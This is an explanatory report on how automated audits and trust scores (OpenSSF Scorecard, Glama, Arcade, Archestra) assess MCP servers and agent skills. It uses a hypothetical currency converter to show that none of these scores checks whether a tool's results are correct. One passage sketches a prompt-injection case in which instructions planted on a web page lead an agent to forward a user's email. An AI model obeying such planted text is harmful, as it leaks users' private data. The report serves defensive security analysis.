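# What automated package audits reveal and hide about tools given to AI agents

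## What is a tool for an AI agent, and what does a package audit look at?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out. The model produces only text, so the program around it supplies tools, which are functions that search a database, send an email or look up the weather when the model calls them. Many of these tools come from outside companies and individual programmers, who publish them in public catalogues called registries, from which anyone can install them.

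Few people look closely at most of the tools listed in registries. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) counted 65,175 listings in June 2026 on ClawHub, the registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, up from 33,399 in March. Almost 78% of the June listings had neither a star nor a comment. Package audits do much of the checking. They automatically inspect a published package and its source repository, then produce a list of findings, a score or a badge.

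### How an agent calls a tool

Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024, and the latest version is dated 28 July 2026, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026). A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server. The client is the application in which the user talks to the model, and it carries messages between the model and the server.

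Suppose someone publishes an MCP server with a single tool, a currency converter. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client first sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server replies with an entry for each tool, containing a name (say, `convert_currency`), a description in ordinary language ("Convert an amount from one currency to another at today's rate") and an input schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the arguments the tool takes (here, an amount and two currency codes). The client passes these entries to the model. When the user asks what 100 dollars is in euros, the model picks the converter and writes out the arguments, and the client sends them to the server in a `tools/call` request. The server runs its code and returns a result, which the model reads before writing a reply.

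At an exchange rate of 0.90 euros to the dollar, converting 100 dollars should give 90 euros. But the converter's code divides by the rate instead of multiplying, so it returns 111.11.

Nothing in the protocol catches this. A server may also publish an output schema, which its results must then fit, but a typical schema for a converter would require only that the amount be a number, so 111.11 would pass. The specification also provides two ways to report failure. One is for faulty requests, such as a call to a tool that does not exist. The other is for errors during execution, such as an outage or a travel date in the past, which the server marks with a flag named `isError` so that the model can correct the arguments and try again. Dividing by 0.90 causes no error during execution, so the flag stays false and the user hears that 100 dollars is worth 111.11 euros.

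The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, and that clients show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. These are sensible guards against an agent mailing out private files. In this case the inputs are just 100, USD and EUR, so the person would rightly approve the call.

A model selects a tool from its name, description and input schema alone, without seeing the code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the visibility gap. It gives the example of a tool whose description mentions only the weather, but whose code also saves the city to a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service.

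Much therefore depends on a few lines of description, which are often poorly written. Glama's *Tool Definition Quality Score (TDQS)* (2026) cites a study of 856 tools on 103 MCP servers in which 97% of the descriptions had at least one defect and 56% failed to state clearly what the tool does. Glama, which runs a large registry of MCP servers, also reports from the research behind its score that models select well-described tools 260% more often than poorly described ones. This gives publishers a reason to write better descriptions, but it also means that a model could choose a clearly described converter that wrongly divides over a poorly described one that correctly multiplies.

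Servers can also attach labels called annotations to a tool, indicating for example that it only reads data or that it may destroy some. These labels are hints. Model Context Protocol (2026) points out that a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway, so clients must distrust the labels unless they trust the server. None of the four behavioural hints concerns the accuracy of a tool's results.

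### Servers, skills and libraries

Agents can also gain abilities from agent skills, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads and follows. Anthropic presented the format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* in October 2025 and published it as an open standard that December. Each folder must contain a file named SKILL.md with a name, a description and the instructions. A licence is optional. According to Agent Skills' *Specification*, the agent reads the name and description of every installed skill at start-up, reads a skill's full instructions once it decides to use that skill, and opens any other files only as the task requires.

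The converter could take this form too. Its SKILL.md might direct the agent to run a script named `convert.py` with an amount and two currency codes. Anthropic's documentation, *Agent Skills*, explains that Claude models run such scripts and receive only the output, so the model would again get 111.11 without seeing the code that produced it. The agent could open the script, since it has read access to the file, but it has no reason to in ordinary use.

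Or the skill might contain no script, only a sentence telling the agent to look up the rate and divide by it. Most published skills are like this. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, collected 67,453 skills and found code files in about 10% of them. In the rest, any problem would come from the written instructions or from how the agent interprets them.

An ordinary software library, which is code that a programmer builds into a program, differs from both. The programmer chooses it once, can read the source, and can test the finished program before anyone relies on it. An agent chooses tools anew in each conversation, based on their descriptions, often with nobody watching. Xiong and Zhang note that a library exports callable code, while a skill's instructions shape which actions an agent selects and in what order. An MCP server is closer to a library than a skill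 is, because it is a conventional program with its own dependencies, and its publisher often distributes it through the same package registries. Auditors could apply their existing checks to servers with little change, but adapting them to skills would be harder.

### Whose permissions apply

Many MCP servers run on the user's own computer, where the client starts them as subprocesses that may have the same privileges as the client. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", and that the standard's local connection is not a sandbox, meaning that it does not isolate the server from the rest of the machine. Model Context Protocol's security guidance advises client developers to sandbox these servers themselves and restrict what they can reach. A remote server runs on someone else's machine and has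 no such direct access to the user's disk, but it receives whatever the agent sends it and can act on the user's accounts as far as the access tokens allow. The same guidance warns against tokens that give access to every file or database at once.

A skill has no process of its own until the agent runs one of its scripts. The agent follows the skill's instructions with its own permissions, which are often the user's (Red Hat, 2026). What those permissions allow depends on the product. Through Anthropic's programming interface, skills run in a sealed container with no network access. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, they have the same network access as any other program on the computer. Anthropic advises users to treat a skill like newly installed software. A library normally runs with the permissions of the program that contains it.

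Xiong and Zhang found signs of privileged actions, such as running shell commands, accessing the network or using credentials, in 85% of the ClawHub skills whose text they could read. Their detector matched patterns in the text and could count a web address as a sign of network access, so the figure measures what skills mention, not what they do when an agent follows them. It still suggests that few skills are limited to harmless advice.

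A grade on a package can only partly establish its risk in advance, because the same skill text gives an agent different powers on different hosts, and the risk also depends on the other tools in the session. A tool that searches a user's email does little harm alone. But if the agent also reads untrusted web pages and can send messages out in the same session, an attacker who plants instructions on one of those pages may get the agent to forward the mail. Model Context Protocol concludes that the risk belongs to the session rather than to any single server.

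### Five layers of inspection

What an inspector could examine in a tool falls into five layers. The converter looks like this at each of them:

| Layer | What there is to examine | The converter |
|---|---|---|
| Project | Licence, maintenance, dependencies, identity of the publisher | Open licence, commits last week, current dependencies |
| Files | Code and text, for malware and risky patterns | Short, tidy code; no shell commands, no stored passwords |
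| Description | Name, input format, wording | Clear and complete |
| Running behaviour | Files, network connections and processes during a run | One request to an exchange-rate service |
| Correctness of results | Returned values against known right answers | 111.11 where 90 is right |

The project layer is the easiest to inspect and the most familiar. Scorecard, a program from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), runs 18 checks on a software project, including whether it has a licence, a security policy, active maintenance and unfixed known vulnerabilities. Most of these are hygiene signals, meaning they show how people run a project. OpenSSF does not intend the result as a definitive report. The official MCP Registry does less. It verifies that a publisher owns the account or web domain in a server's name, and according to Model Context Protocol, it leaves security scanning to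 the underlying package registries and the catalogues that build on it.

Scanners examine a skill's files. Koc and colleagues describe three that ClawHub applies to every skill. VirusTotal combines the results of about seventy antivirus engines. A static scanner, which reads files without running them, searches for patterns such as exposed passwords or dangerous commands. NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses pattern rules and a language model to assess the skill's instructions and declared powers, so it also covers the description layer. According to the paper, none of the three fully observes what happens when an agent runs the skill. As an example of the output, the audit of one skill in Gen Agent Trust Hub's *claude-skills-overview-2026* (2026) ends in "Pass" and a risk level of "SAFE", on the grounds that the skill's links lead to well-known organisations and the shell commands in its examples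 have a legitimate use.

Some audits now grade tool descriptions too. Arcade's *How ToolBench scores MCP servers* bases half of a local server's grade on the quality of its tool definitions and the rest on how well it follows the protocol and is maintained, including its licence. Glama grades each description on six points, such as whether it makes the tool's purpose clear and discloses side effects. Glama's registry lists these grades alongside other information about the server. In one listing, the definitions of the server's six tools average 3.8 out of 5, and the server has a README file, no licence, no use in the past 30 days and no known security issues.

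Fewer audits examine how a tool behaves when it runs. Glama builds each open-source server, starts it in a throwaway virtual machine and records which files it touches, which hosts it contacts and which other programs it launches. This improves on reading files, because code that hides its purpose from a scanner still has to open a network connection to contact a host. But the patterns Glama publishes are signs of attack or overreach, such as a program reading the user's login keys. None of the steps it describes compares a tool's answer with a known correct one, though Glama keeps part of its rule list private and may run checks it doesn't describe.

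Audits largely leave the fifth layer unchecked. Arcade writes of its own scores, "They don't test whether a tool returns correct results". The converter could pass every other kind of check even though it divides where it should multiply. Active maintenance may improve the odds that somebody reports the fault, but correcting it would leave the licence, commit history, dependencies and description unchanged, so no hygiene signal distinguishes the faulty version from the repaired one. Pattern matching on the code would also miss the fault, because dividing by that rate is the correct way to turn euros into dollars, and the line is wrong only because this tool is meant to do the reverse. A reviewer who read the code alongside the description might well spot the fault, but that is a different task from looking for known dangers.

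### Correct and safe

A tool is correct if it returns the result its description promises for the input it receives. It is safe if calling it has no harmful effects, meaning that it changes, deletes, uses up or sends only what the people affected have knowingly accepted. Shi and colleagues draw a similar line between a tool's functionality and its effects on the environment, and judge both against the tool's description. But an accurate description isn't enough to make a tool safe, because an agent can still do damage with a tool that is openly described as erasing a folder.

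An honestly written tool can give wrong answers, as the converter does, even though it hides nothing and reads or changes nothing it shouldn't. A tool can also give correct answers while doing harm that a test of its answers alone would miss. Shi and colleagues give the example of a file search that returns the matching files but also uploads the user's query to a remote server without disclosing it. In another version, the tool opens the search folder to every user of the machine before it returns the same correct list.

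Wrong answers do cause harm. A user who pays a 100-dollar invoice with 111.11 euros has overpaid by 23%. But that loss happens outside the tool, when the user relies on the number. A monitor that watches the converter's files and network connections would record one ordinary request for an exchange rate.

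## How are trust scores calculated?

A trust score combines several signals about a package or its publisher into one number or grade, usually with a weighted average. The harder part is choosing which signals to collect and how to turn each one into a number. OpenSSF documents these choices in detail for Scorecard and publishes weekly results for a million projects, so its score is the easiest to examine.

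### What Scorecard looks for

OpenSSF launched Scorecard in November 2020 to generate security scores for open-source projects automatically, as OpenSSF's *Build better security habits, one test at a time* recounts. Each of Scorecard's 18 checks has a risk level, which fixes how much it counts:

| Risk level | Weight | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 10 | Dangerous-Workflow |
| High | 7.5 | Binary-Artifacts, Branch-Protection, Code-Review, Dependency-Update-Tool, Maintained, Signed-Releases, Token-Permissions, Vulnerabilities |
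| Medium | 5 | Fuzzing, Packaging, Pinned-Dependencies, SAST, Security-Policy |
| Low | 2.5 | CI-Tests, CII-Best-Practices, Contributors, License |

OpenSSF also lists a nineteenth check, Webhooks, which is still experimental.

The Maintained check measures recent activity. Under the rules that OpenSSF documented in May 2024, a project gets 10 if it has had at least one commit (a recorded change to the code) per week over the previous 90 days. It gets a partial score if its members have been active on the issue tracker, where users report problems, and 0 if its owner has archived it. A project less than 90 days old can't pass. OpenSSF notes that inactivity isn't always a problem. For example, a library that determines whether an integer is even would hardly ever need an update. A currency converter also needs few updates.

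Code-Review checks roughly the last 30 commits for signs that a second person reviewed each change. An explicit approval counts, and so does a merge by someone other than the change's author. Reviews by bots, including AI reviewers, don't count because they give no assurance that a second human understands the code. The check can't show how closely the reviewer read the change. OpenSSF notes that the reviewer might miss a fault, collude with a malicious developer, or be that developer using a second account.

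The License and Security-Policy checks detect files. A project gets 6 points for having a licence file, 3 more if the file is in the top-level directory, and the last point if the main open-source bodies recognise the licence. A security policy, which tells people how to report a vulnerability, earns 6 points for an email or web address, 3 for some text around it, and 1 for at least two matches with patterns such as "vuln", "disclos" or a number of days. A short template with an address filled in could get full marks even if nobody reads the reports sent there.

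Scorecard's Vulnerabilities check looks up the project and its dependencies in OSV, a public database of known flaws. This is the check most directly about the software itself, but it finds only flaws that someone has already reported and catalogued.

Fuzzing means feeding a program unexpected or random data to expose bugs. Scorecard gives credit for fuzzing if the project is listed in OSS-Fuzz, a public fuzzing service, uses the related tool ClusterFuzzLite, or contains certain kinds of fuzzing functions, but it does no fuzzing itself. CI-Tests similarly searches the records of recent changes for the names of well-known testing services. The SAST check looks for the use of a static application security testing tool. Signed-Releases looks for signature files by name and does not verify the signatures.

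So projects earn most of these marks for having a practice. That is reasonable to measure across a million projects, since a program can easily detect whether a practice is present but usually not how good it is.

### From eighteen checks to one number

Each check returns a score from 0 to 10, or −1 if it is inconclusive, as when Signed-Releases finds no releases to examine. The overall score is the weighted average of the conclusive checks:

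score = sum of (weight × check score) ÷ sum of weights

An inconclusive check drops out of both sums, so it neither helps nor hurts.

Suppose OpenSSF's weekly scan covers the converter that returns 111.11 euros for 100 dollars instead of 90. The scan omits CI-Tests, Contributors and Dependency-Update-Tool because they would require too many requests to GitHub at that scale. If five other checks are inconclusive, ten remain.

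Code-Review, Maintained, Vulnerabilities and Binary-Artifacts (which looks for compiled programs that nobody can review) each score 10 at a weight of 7.5, adding 300. Branch-Protection, which checks for settings that stop people from changing the main code without approval, scores 8 at the same weight and adds 60. Security-Policy, SAST and Fuzzing have a weight of 5. The first two score 10 and add 100, while Fuzzing scores 0. License and Best Practices have a weight of 2.5. License scores 10 and adds 25, but Best Practices scores 0 because the converter doesn't have the badge, an OpenSSF award for secure development. Dividing the total of 485 by 57.5, the sum of the ten weights, gives the converter a score of 8.4.

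The score of 8.4 depends partly on which checks the person running the scan included. A developer who included the three omitted checks might find that every change is tested (10), no tool updates dependencies (0) and no contributors list an employer (0). The sums would then be 510 and 70, giving the same project a score of 7.3. Correcting the converter's division would not change the 8.4.

### What the average hides

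The formula reproduces the scores of real projects. On 12 May, OpenSSF (2026) gave 7.8 to powertools-mcp, an MCP server from the aws-powertools account on GitHub. The server scored 4 out of 10 on the vulnerabilities check because it had six known vulnerabilities, and it scored 0 for Code-Review. Two checks were inconclusive, including Signed-Releases, because the project had published no releases. If it had published unsigned releases, Signed-Releases would have scored 0 instead of being left out of the calculation, and the overall score would have been 7.25.

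The project scored 0 on Code-Review because of a single unapproved change, even though the Maintained check counted 30 commits. Presumably bots made most of those commits and Code-Review excluded them. If so, automatic updates account for much of the project's maintenance score of 10.

On 21 April, OpenSSF (2026) gave an overall score of 7.0 to slsa-github-generator, a tool that produces signed records of how software was built. The tool had 95 known vulnerabilities and scored 0 on the Vulnerabilities check. That check made up only 7.5% of the weight used in the total, so a perfect result would have raised the overall score by 0.75. Someone who saw only the overall score couldn't tell that the tool had so many known vulnerabilities. The count may exaggerate the danger, though, since a flaw in a dependency doesn't always affect the program that uses it.

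Another MCP server, alphafold-sovereign-mcp, also received a 7.0 from OpenSSF (2026), on 19 May. It had no known vulnerabilities, but none of its 30 most recent changes had been approved by a second person, and its automated workflows had broader permissions than they should have. slsa-github-generator had full marks for both review and permissions. A company worried about known flaws would prefer alphafold-sovereign-mcp, while one worried about a rogue developer would prefer slsa-github-generator, but the overall score doesn't show this difference.

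OpenSSF warns that an aggregate score doesn't show which individual practices a repository follows, that a project can reach the same score in several ways, and that scores change as the checks do. For example, the Code-Review rules documented in May 2024 deducted 7 points for a single unreviewed human change, so powertools-mcp would have scored 3 on that check instead of 0.

Scorecard's version 5 therefore added structured results, which report specific facts separately. A user who only wants to know whether the owner has archived a repository can request that result and ignore the Maintained score. *Scorecard v6* (justaugustus, 2026), written by a Scorecard maintainer, proposes going further and turning the program into an "evidence engine" that would label each requirement in an outside security standard as pass, fail or unknown, alongside the existing scores. OpenSSF merged the proposal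 on 30 March 2026 as documentation, without any code.

The "unknown" label would be an improvement because it would show missing evidence that an average leaves out. Much of the evidence is missing for the OSPS Baseline, the standard that the project chose to start with. A coverage analysis found that Scorecard's existing probes fully covered 8 of the standard's 59 controls, partly covered 17, and missed 31. The other 3 were not observable.

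### Glama's score for tool definitions

Scorecard treats an MCP server like any other repository, while registries for agent tools have built their own scores around what a model needs when it chooses a tool. Shree (2026) argued for this approach in *Why Most MCP Tools Fail Silently, and How To Measure It*, a talk at a developer conference in Mumbai, saying that most MCP servers "don't break because of bugs" but because their descriptions are too vague for an agent to choose reliably. The talk gives figures only for descriptions and no count of bugs, so the comparison is unsupported. Shree's argument does explain what Glama decided to measure.

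Glama scores each tool on six dimensions, from 1 to 5. The weights below come from Glama's *Server Quality Checklist*, and the results across the registry from Shree:

| Dimension | Weight | What it asks | Mean score | Share of tools below 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose clarity | 25% | Is it clear what the tool does? | 4.47 | 4.0% |
| Usage guidelines | 20% | When should an agent call it, and when not? | 3.03 | 44.5% |
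| Behavioural transparency | 20% | Does the description disclose side effects? | 2.90 | 46.1% |
| Parameter semantics | 15% | Are the inputs unambiguous? | 3.19 | 14.0% |
| Conciseness and structure | 10% | Is the description free of padding? | 4.47 | 3.8% |
| Contextual completeness | 10% | Can a model call the tool without looking anything up? | 3.23 | 32.8% |

The scoring has four stages. First, a program extracts facts from the tool's definition, such as the number of parameters, and computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes if the definition does. Two automatic checks then reject clear failures, such as a tool with no description. A language model scores the remaining tools on the six dimensions and must justify each score in two or three sentences. Finally, a program validates the scores and converts them into a total and a tier. A tool needs a total of at least 3.5 for an A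 and at least 3.0 for a B, and Glama counts both as passing.

The model that does the scoring receives only the tool's definition, exactly as a server sends it to a client. One of Shree's slides describes the scope as "Tool definition - not behavior." This limits even the Glama dimension that sounds most like a test of behaviour, which is whether a description discloses side effects accurately. The model can catch little more than contradictions within the definition, such as a description that mentions deleting files next to a label that marks the tool read-only.

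Glama checks for updates every five minutes. If a definition's fingerprint hasn't changed, Glama keeps the old score without calling the language model, which keeps costs down. Correcting only the converter's code would therefore not trigger a new score.

Shree reports that 54.1% of about 362,000 tools got an A and 73.5% passed. Applying the weights to the mean marks gives about 3.55, so the average tool just earns an A, even though nearly half of all tools score below 3 for disclosing side effects. A tool could get the lowest mark on that dimension and full marks on the others and still total 4.2, well into the A range. Shree makes the general point that the composite score hides where tools fail.

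Glama then combines the scores of a server's tools, giving 60% of the weight to the mean and 40% to the lowest score. If five tools score 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 2.0, the mean is 4.0 and the server's definition score is 0.6 × 4.0 + 0.4 × 2.0 = 3.2. The one bad description lowers the server's score by 1.3 points, compared with 0.5 under a plain average. The larger penalty seems right for agents, because the model reads every definition on the server, and a muddled one can lead it to call that tool when it should call another.

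The definition score makes up 70% of the server's overall score. The other 30% is coherence, or how well the tools work as a set. Coherence has four equally weighted parts: whether an agent can tell the tools apart, whether their names are consistent, whether the number of tools is sensible, and whether the set has gaps. If the server in the example scored 4.0 for coherence, its total would be 0.7 × 3.2 + 0.3 × 4.0 = 3.44, a high B.

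The converter has only one tool, so its mean and minimum tool scores are the same. If it scores 5 for purpose, parameters and conciseness and 4 for the rest, its definition score is 4.5. With a coherence score of 4.0, its overall score is 4.35, which is an A.

Glama also says that its regular scans of code and documentation confirm that a server "is working as expected". Based on the steps Glama has published, this can mean only that the server builds, starts and lists its tools. Glama reports findings from these trial runs separately from the quality score.

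### Arcade and Archestra

Arcade revised its ToolBench score during 2026. *How We Score Every MCP Server* describes the version in force in June. A server with public source code got 50% of its score from its tool definitions, 20% from its use of the protocol and 30% from "supportability", which included GitHub stars, the licence, the date of the last change and the number of contributors. A server that Arcade could reach only over the network got 40% from its use of the protocol, 30% from security and 30% from supportability, and its tool definitions didn't count.

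By November, Arcade had adapted the rules to the July edition of the MCP standard. The weights for local servers stayed the same. Hosted servers now get 30% of their score from definitions, 30% from the protocol, 20% from security and 20% from supportability. The security score comes from live checks of how the server authorises its users. Hosted servers have no public repository, so they all get the same neutral value for supportability, and that 20% can't distinguish one from another. Arcade stores the version of the rules with each result so that a change in the method isn't mistaken for a change in the server.

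Archestra, which runs a catalogue of close to 900 MCP servers, divides its 100 points differently. As of May 2026, according to Chi's *How the Archestra MCP server quality score works*, it gives 40 points for the protocol features a server implements, 20 for GitHub figures, 20 for documentation and 20 for code quality. Among the protocol features, offering tools is worth 8 points and supporting a local connection 4. The listed features add up to 42, so presumably there is a cap. A project with more than 1,000 GitHub stars gets 10 points for them, and one with fewer than 10 gets none. Most of the documentation points are for the README file, and a few are for linking back to Archestra's catalogue or badge. Code quality covers how many dependencies a server has, how obscure they are, and whether the project automates its builds and publishes releases.

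These two scores can differ sharply for the same server. Suppose the converter runs locally and offers only its one tool. Arcade treats a server that offers only tools as fully compliant, but caps a local server's protocol mark at 50 because it can't test a local connection over the network. With 95 for definitions and 90 for supportability, the converter gets 84.5, an A. On Archestra's scale, it gets 12 of the 40 protocol points, so its total can't exceed 72.

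Adding features could widen the gap, because the same code could raise a server's Archestra score and lower its Arcade score. Archestra's May rules gave a total of 11 points for three optional features, which were sampling (the server asks the client's model to generate text), roots (the client lists the folders the server may use), and logging. The July standard deprecated how servers use all three, and Arcade now deducts points for relying on them.

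The weights express judgements about what matters, so no fact about the converter settles which score is right. Chi defends Archestra's weights by arguing that a working server depends on implementing the protocol, not on stars or a README. Glama based its dimensions on research into which tools models select. OpenSSF describes every step in producing Scorecard's results as "opinionated", including the choice of which checks to leave out. Only measurement can show whether any of these scores is associated with safer software.

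Chi advises readers to move on from a server that scores below 40 and to review even one that scores 95 independently before using it for anything important. A score of 95 means the server's author has "done their homework", but it can't predict whether they will publish a malicious update next week.

### Inputs that depend on right answers

Each score has many inputs, and hardly any of them have a connection to whether a tool's results are correct:

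| Score | Inputs | Inputs that depend on correct results |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | Repository files and settings, change history, known vulnerabilities | None directly; CI-Tests and Fuzzing give credit for having tests |
| Glama quality score | Tool names, descriptions, input formats and labels; how the tools fit together | None |
| Arcade ToolBench, local servers | Tool definitions, protocol support in the source code, signs of maintenance | None |
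| Arcade ToolBench, hosted servers | Tool definitions, live checks of protocol and authorisation | None |
| Archestra | Protocol features, stars, contributors, issues, documentation, dependencies, build process | None directly; an automated build may include tests |

CI-Tests comes closest to checking whether the code gives correct results. It accounts for 2.5 of the 105 points of weight in a full Scorecard run, or 2.4%, and a project earns them whatever its tests examine. A natural test for the converter would turn 100 dollars into euros and back. The faulty code divides by 0.90 and gets 111.11, then divides by the reverse rate of 1.11 and gets 100. The two errors cancel, so the test passes, and if it runs on every change, the converter gets 10 out of 10 for CI-Tests.

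User complaints don't help much either. Archestra gives up to 4 points for an active issue tracker because it treats bug reports as a sign of real use, so the converter's score could go up if people noticed the wrong conversions and reported them.

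## Do higher scores go with safer software?

Trust scores like Scorecard's are based on the assumption that well-run projects produce safer software. Testing that assumption requires a separate measure of safety. Researchers have mostly counted reported vulnerabilities, which are easy to collect but incomplete.

### More reports at higher scores

An early test gave the opposite of the expected result. Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, combined Scorecard results with vulnerability reports for 2,422 packages from npm and PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python code. They built four statistical models to predict how many vulnerabilities a package had from its results on individual checks. Three explained 9% to 12% of the variation between packages (R-squared). The fourth did slightly worse than guessing the average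 every time.

Each extra point in the overall score was associated with about 0.5 more reported vulnerabilities, although the score explained only 4% of the variation.

Popularity could explain this result even if good practices don't make software worse. The packages had 72 million downloads on average, and popular software attracts attackers and researchers. Suppose a carefully run, popular library contains 10 flaws and its users have found 8 of them, while a neglected library contains 20 flaws and its few users have found 2. Judged by reported flaws, the neglected library looks four times safer. Zahan and colleagues suggested popularity as an explanation but didn't control for it. *DCI* (2026), which proposes a trust index for software dependencies, still cites their result and gives the same explanation.

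Public reports can omit nearly all of a program's vulnerabilities. Zahan and colleagues cite a study of OpenMRS, a medical records system, in which researchers found 1,047 vulnerabilities using five detection techniques. The public record listed 11 at the time.

The sample also included only packages with at least one reported vulnerability, so it lacked the clean packages that a good score should identify. Scorecard mostly measures recent activity, while the reports covered each package's whole history. A project that improved its practices after a bad year would therefore have a high score and a long list of vulnerabilities.

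### A larger study with a different answer

Zahan and Williams tried to fix these problems in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (2025). They collected Scorecard results for 146,951 npm packages, including many with no known vulnerabilities. They counted only vulnerabilities open at the time, in either the package's own repository or its dependencies. They also measured how long each package kept using outdated dependencies, and how long it kept using vulnerable ones after a fixed version came out. They could calculate this repair time for only about 22,000 packages, because the dependencies of the rest had either no reported vulnerabilities or only unpatched ones.

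The average package had 16.4 open vulnerabilities, but the median was 1, so a minority of packages had most of them. Repairs took almost three years on average.

Zahan and Williams first ran regressions to estimate how each outcome changed with a project's score, holding constant the project's age, size, downloads, number of dependencies and volume of contributions. Higher scores went with fewer open vulnerabilities, faster repairs and faster updates.

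Zahan and Williams then used propensity score matching, a way of imitating an experiment with real-world data. Well-scored packages tend to have more contributors, so a plain comparison mixes up the effect of good practices with the effect of a bigger team. They split the packages at the median score and used the same features to estimate each package's chance of landing in the upper half. Then they paired each upper-half package with a lower-half package that had nearly the same chance. For example, they would pair a high-scoring package that had an estimated 70% chance of a high score with a low-scoring package that had about the same chance.

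If the two groups are alike in everything else that matters, the remaining difference in outcomes comes from the practices. That assumption is doubtful, and the data don't cover a project's funding or its developers' skill. The data also come from a single point in time, so they can't show whether the good practices came before the good outcomes.

The results for vulnerabilities and updates held after matching, but the result for repairs reversed. Packages with higher scores took 74.7 days longer to replace vulnerable dependencies. The delay appeared among smaller, older projects with few contributors, while larger and newer projects with high scores were faster. Zahan and Williams suggested that security practices add to the workload of small teams.

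That finding did not hold when Zahan and Williams revised the paper in August 2025 under a new title, *Assumptions to Evidence*, using about 145,000 packages. In the revision, higher adoption of the practices was associated with 5.2 fewer vulnerabilities, 52.3 days faster updates, and 216.8 days faster repairs. The number of packages had hardly changed, so the estimate for repairs must depend heavily on analytical choices and deserves little weight in either direction. The results for vulnerabilities and updates were in the same direction in both versions.

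### How large is the effect?

The size of the effect is harder to pin down. In the first version, the regression gave a coefficient of −1.4 for open vulnerabilities, and Zahan and Williams took this to mean 1.4 fewer vulnerabilities for each extra point of score. But they describe a model with a log link, which predicts the logarithm of the expected count. A coefficient of −1.4 therefore multiplies the count by e^−1.4, or about 0.25. A package with 16 expected vulnerabilities would have 4 if its score were one point higher, and 1 if it were two points higher. Unless they converted the coefficient before printing it, which they don't mention, the model predicts 75% fewer vulnerabilities per point. (A separate part of the model handles packages that would have none in any case.)

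| Outcome | Coefficient, first version | Meaning for each extra point | Matched comparison, first version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open vulnerabilities | −1.4 | 75% fewer | −1.9 | 5.2 fewer |
| Time to repair vulnerable dependencies | −0.1 | 10% shorter | 74.7 days longer | 216.8 days shorter |
| Time to update dependencies | −0.2 | 18% shorter | −0.5 | 52.3 days shorter |

The matched figure of −0.5 for updates has no stated unit. If the unit is days, the difference is trivial next to an average of 634 days. If the figure is on a logarithmic scale, updates took about 39% less time.

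A drop of 75% per point is suspiciously large, and part of it may be circular. Zahan and Williams took their vulnerability counts from Scorecard's own Vulnerabilities check, which starts at 10 and loses a point for each known vulnerability. That check also counts toward the overall score, and they don't describe removing it in the first version of the paper.

The Vulnerabilities check alone could noticeably change a package's score. Five checks each gave no conclusive result for more than 70% of the repositories, and the study's data source omits three others. A typical package therefore has the same ten checks as the currency converter, with a total weight of 57.5. The Vulnerabilities check has a weight of 7.5, or 13% of the total. If two packages follow identical practices but one has ten open vulnerabilities and the other has none, the first scores 1.3 points lower. That gap is wide for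 this sample, since about 90% of the packages scored 3.6 or less.

The 2022 study avoided this problem by luck. None of its packages had an open vulnerability in the database Scorecard uses, so the check couldn't distinguish between them.

Zahan and Williams also analysed twelve practices individually, apparently leaving out the Vulnerabilities check, which would otherwise have ranked first. Together, the practices explained 38% of the variation in open vulnerabilities, far more than in 2022. After matching, packages did better if they had active maintenance, protected branches, a licence, or pinned dependencies (the project specifies the exact versions it uses). Packages with code review had more open vulnerabilities, perhaps because reviewers find flaws that would otherwise stay hidden.

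A licence file can't prevent a vulnerability, but developers who remember to add one presumably take care over other things too. This makes the file useful for predicting safety, but only as long as careful developers are the ones who add it.

The link between good practices and fewer known vulnerabilities is probably real, though smaller than the −1.4 implies. Because 90% of packages score 3.6 or below, splitting them at the median mostly compares poor scores with even poorer ones, which is little help to someone choosing between a server that scores 7.0 and one that scores 8.4. All three outcomes concern known vulnerabilities and old dependencies, not whether the software gives right answers.

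### Are popular agent tools safer?

Both of those studies cover ordinary libraries. There is less research on agent tools, and most of it concerns popularity, which some registries, such as Archestra, reward directly.

Xiong and Zhang tested whether seven simple features of the skills on ClawHub predicted that a skill would still be in the registry later, and none did so consistently. The features were downloads, stars, two measures of how many versions a skill had, the number of files, and the presence and number of scripts. In the March data, skills with more downloads were less likely to remain, but in the June data they were more likely to. Among the June listings that had already existed in March, skills with more downloads were again less likely to remain. After adjustment for age, a one-standard-deviation increase in downloads (on a log scale) roughly halved the odds of remaining in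 this group.

But a dangerous skill can stay listed for months, and a skill may disappear either because the registry removed it as malware or because its author lost interest. The result therefore doesn't show whether downloads predict danger. It also rests on few disappearances. Three weeks later, 97.5% of the June listings were still there, and only 465 of the older ones had gone.

The finding bears on how registries build scores. While ClawHub was doubling in size, the relationship between downloads and continued listing reversed. A formula that gives downloads a fixed weight could therefore become wrong within a few months, even if someone checked it carefully at the start. Xiong and Zhang warn against using such figures as a lasting scorecard. They excluded ClawHub's own composite scores from the test because they considered those scores too opaque.

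Most skills have little popularity to measure. Only 1.7% of the June listings had a comment, although 99.8% named an owner and 99.5% displayed the status of an automated review. A page can therefore look well documented even when no user has left any sign of examining the skill. Among the skills with neither a star nor a comment, 42,160 mentioned at least one kind of privileged action. Skills with comments mentioned slightly more kinds on average (2.9 against 2.3), so a lack of feedback doesn't suggest that a skill requests unusual powers.

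TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You* directly compares the popularity of MCP servers with their security flaws. TrendAI is part of the security company Trend Micro and sells protection for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in finding MCP servers unsafe. Its researchers matched 9,695 servers with listings they collected between November 2025 and March 2026. For the flaws, they used results from an earlier AI-driven analysis of the servers' code, some of which they had verified by hand. They found flaws in 2,259 servers, or 23%, not counting those whose only problem was a lack of authentication.

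TrendAI grouped servers by their number of stars and found that the average number of flaws hardly differed between groups. The average also differed little between verified and unverified servers, and between servers with many and few recorded changes. Servers with no recorded changes of their own were the exception and had the most flaws, which TrendAI attributes to copies that inherited flaws from the original projects.

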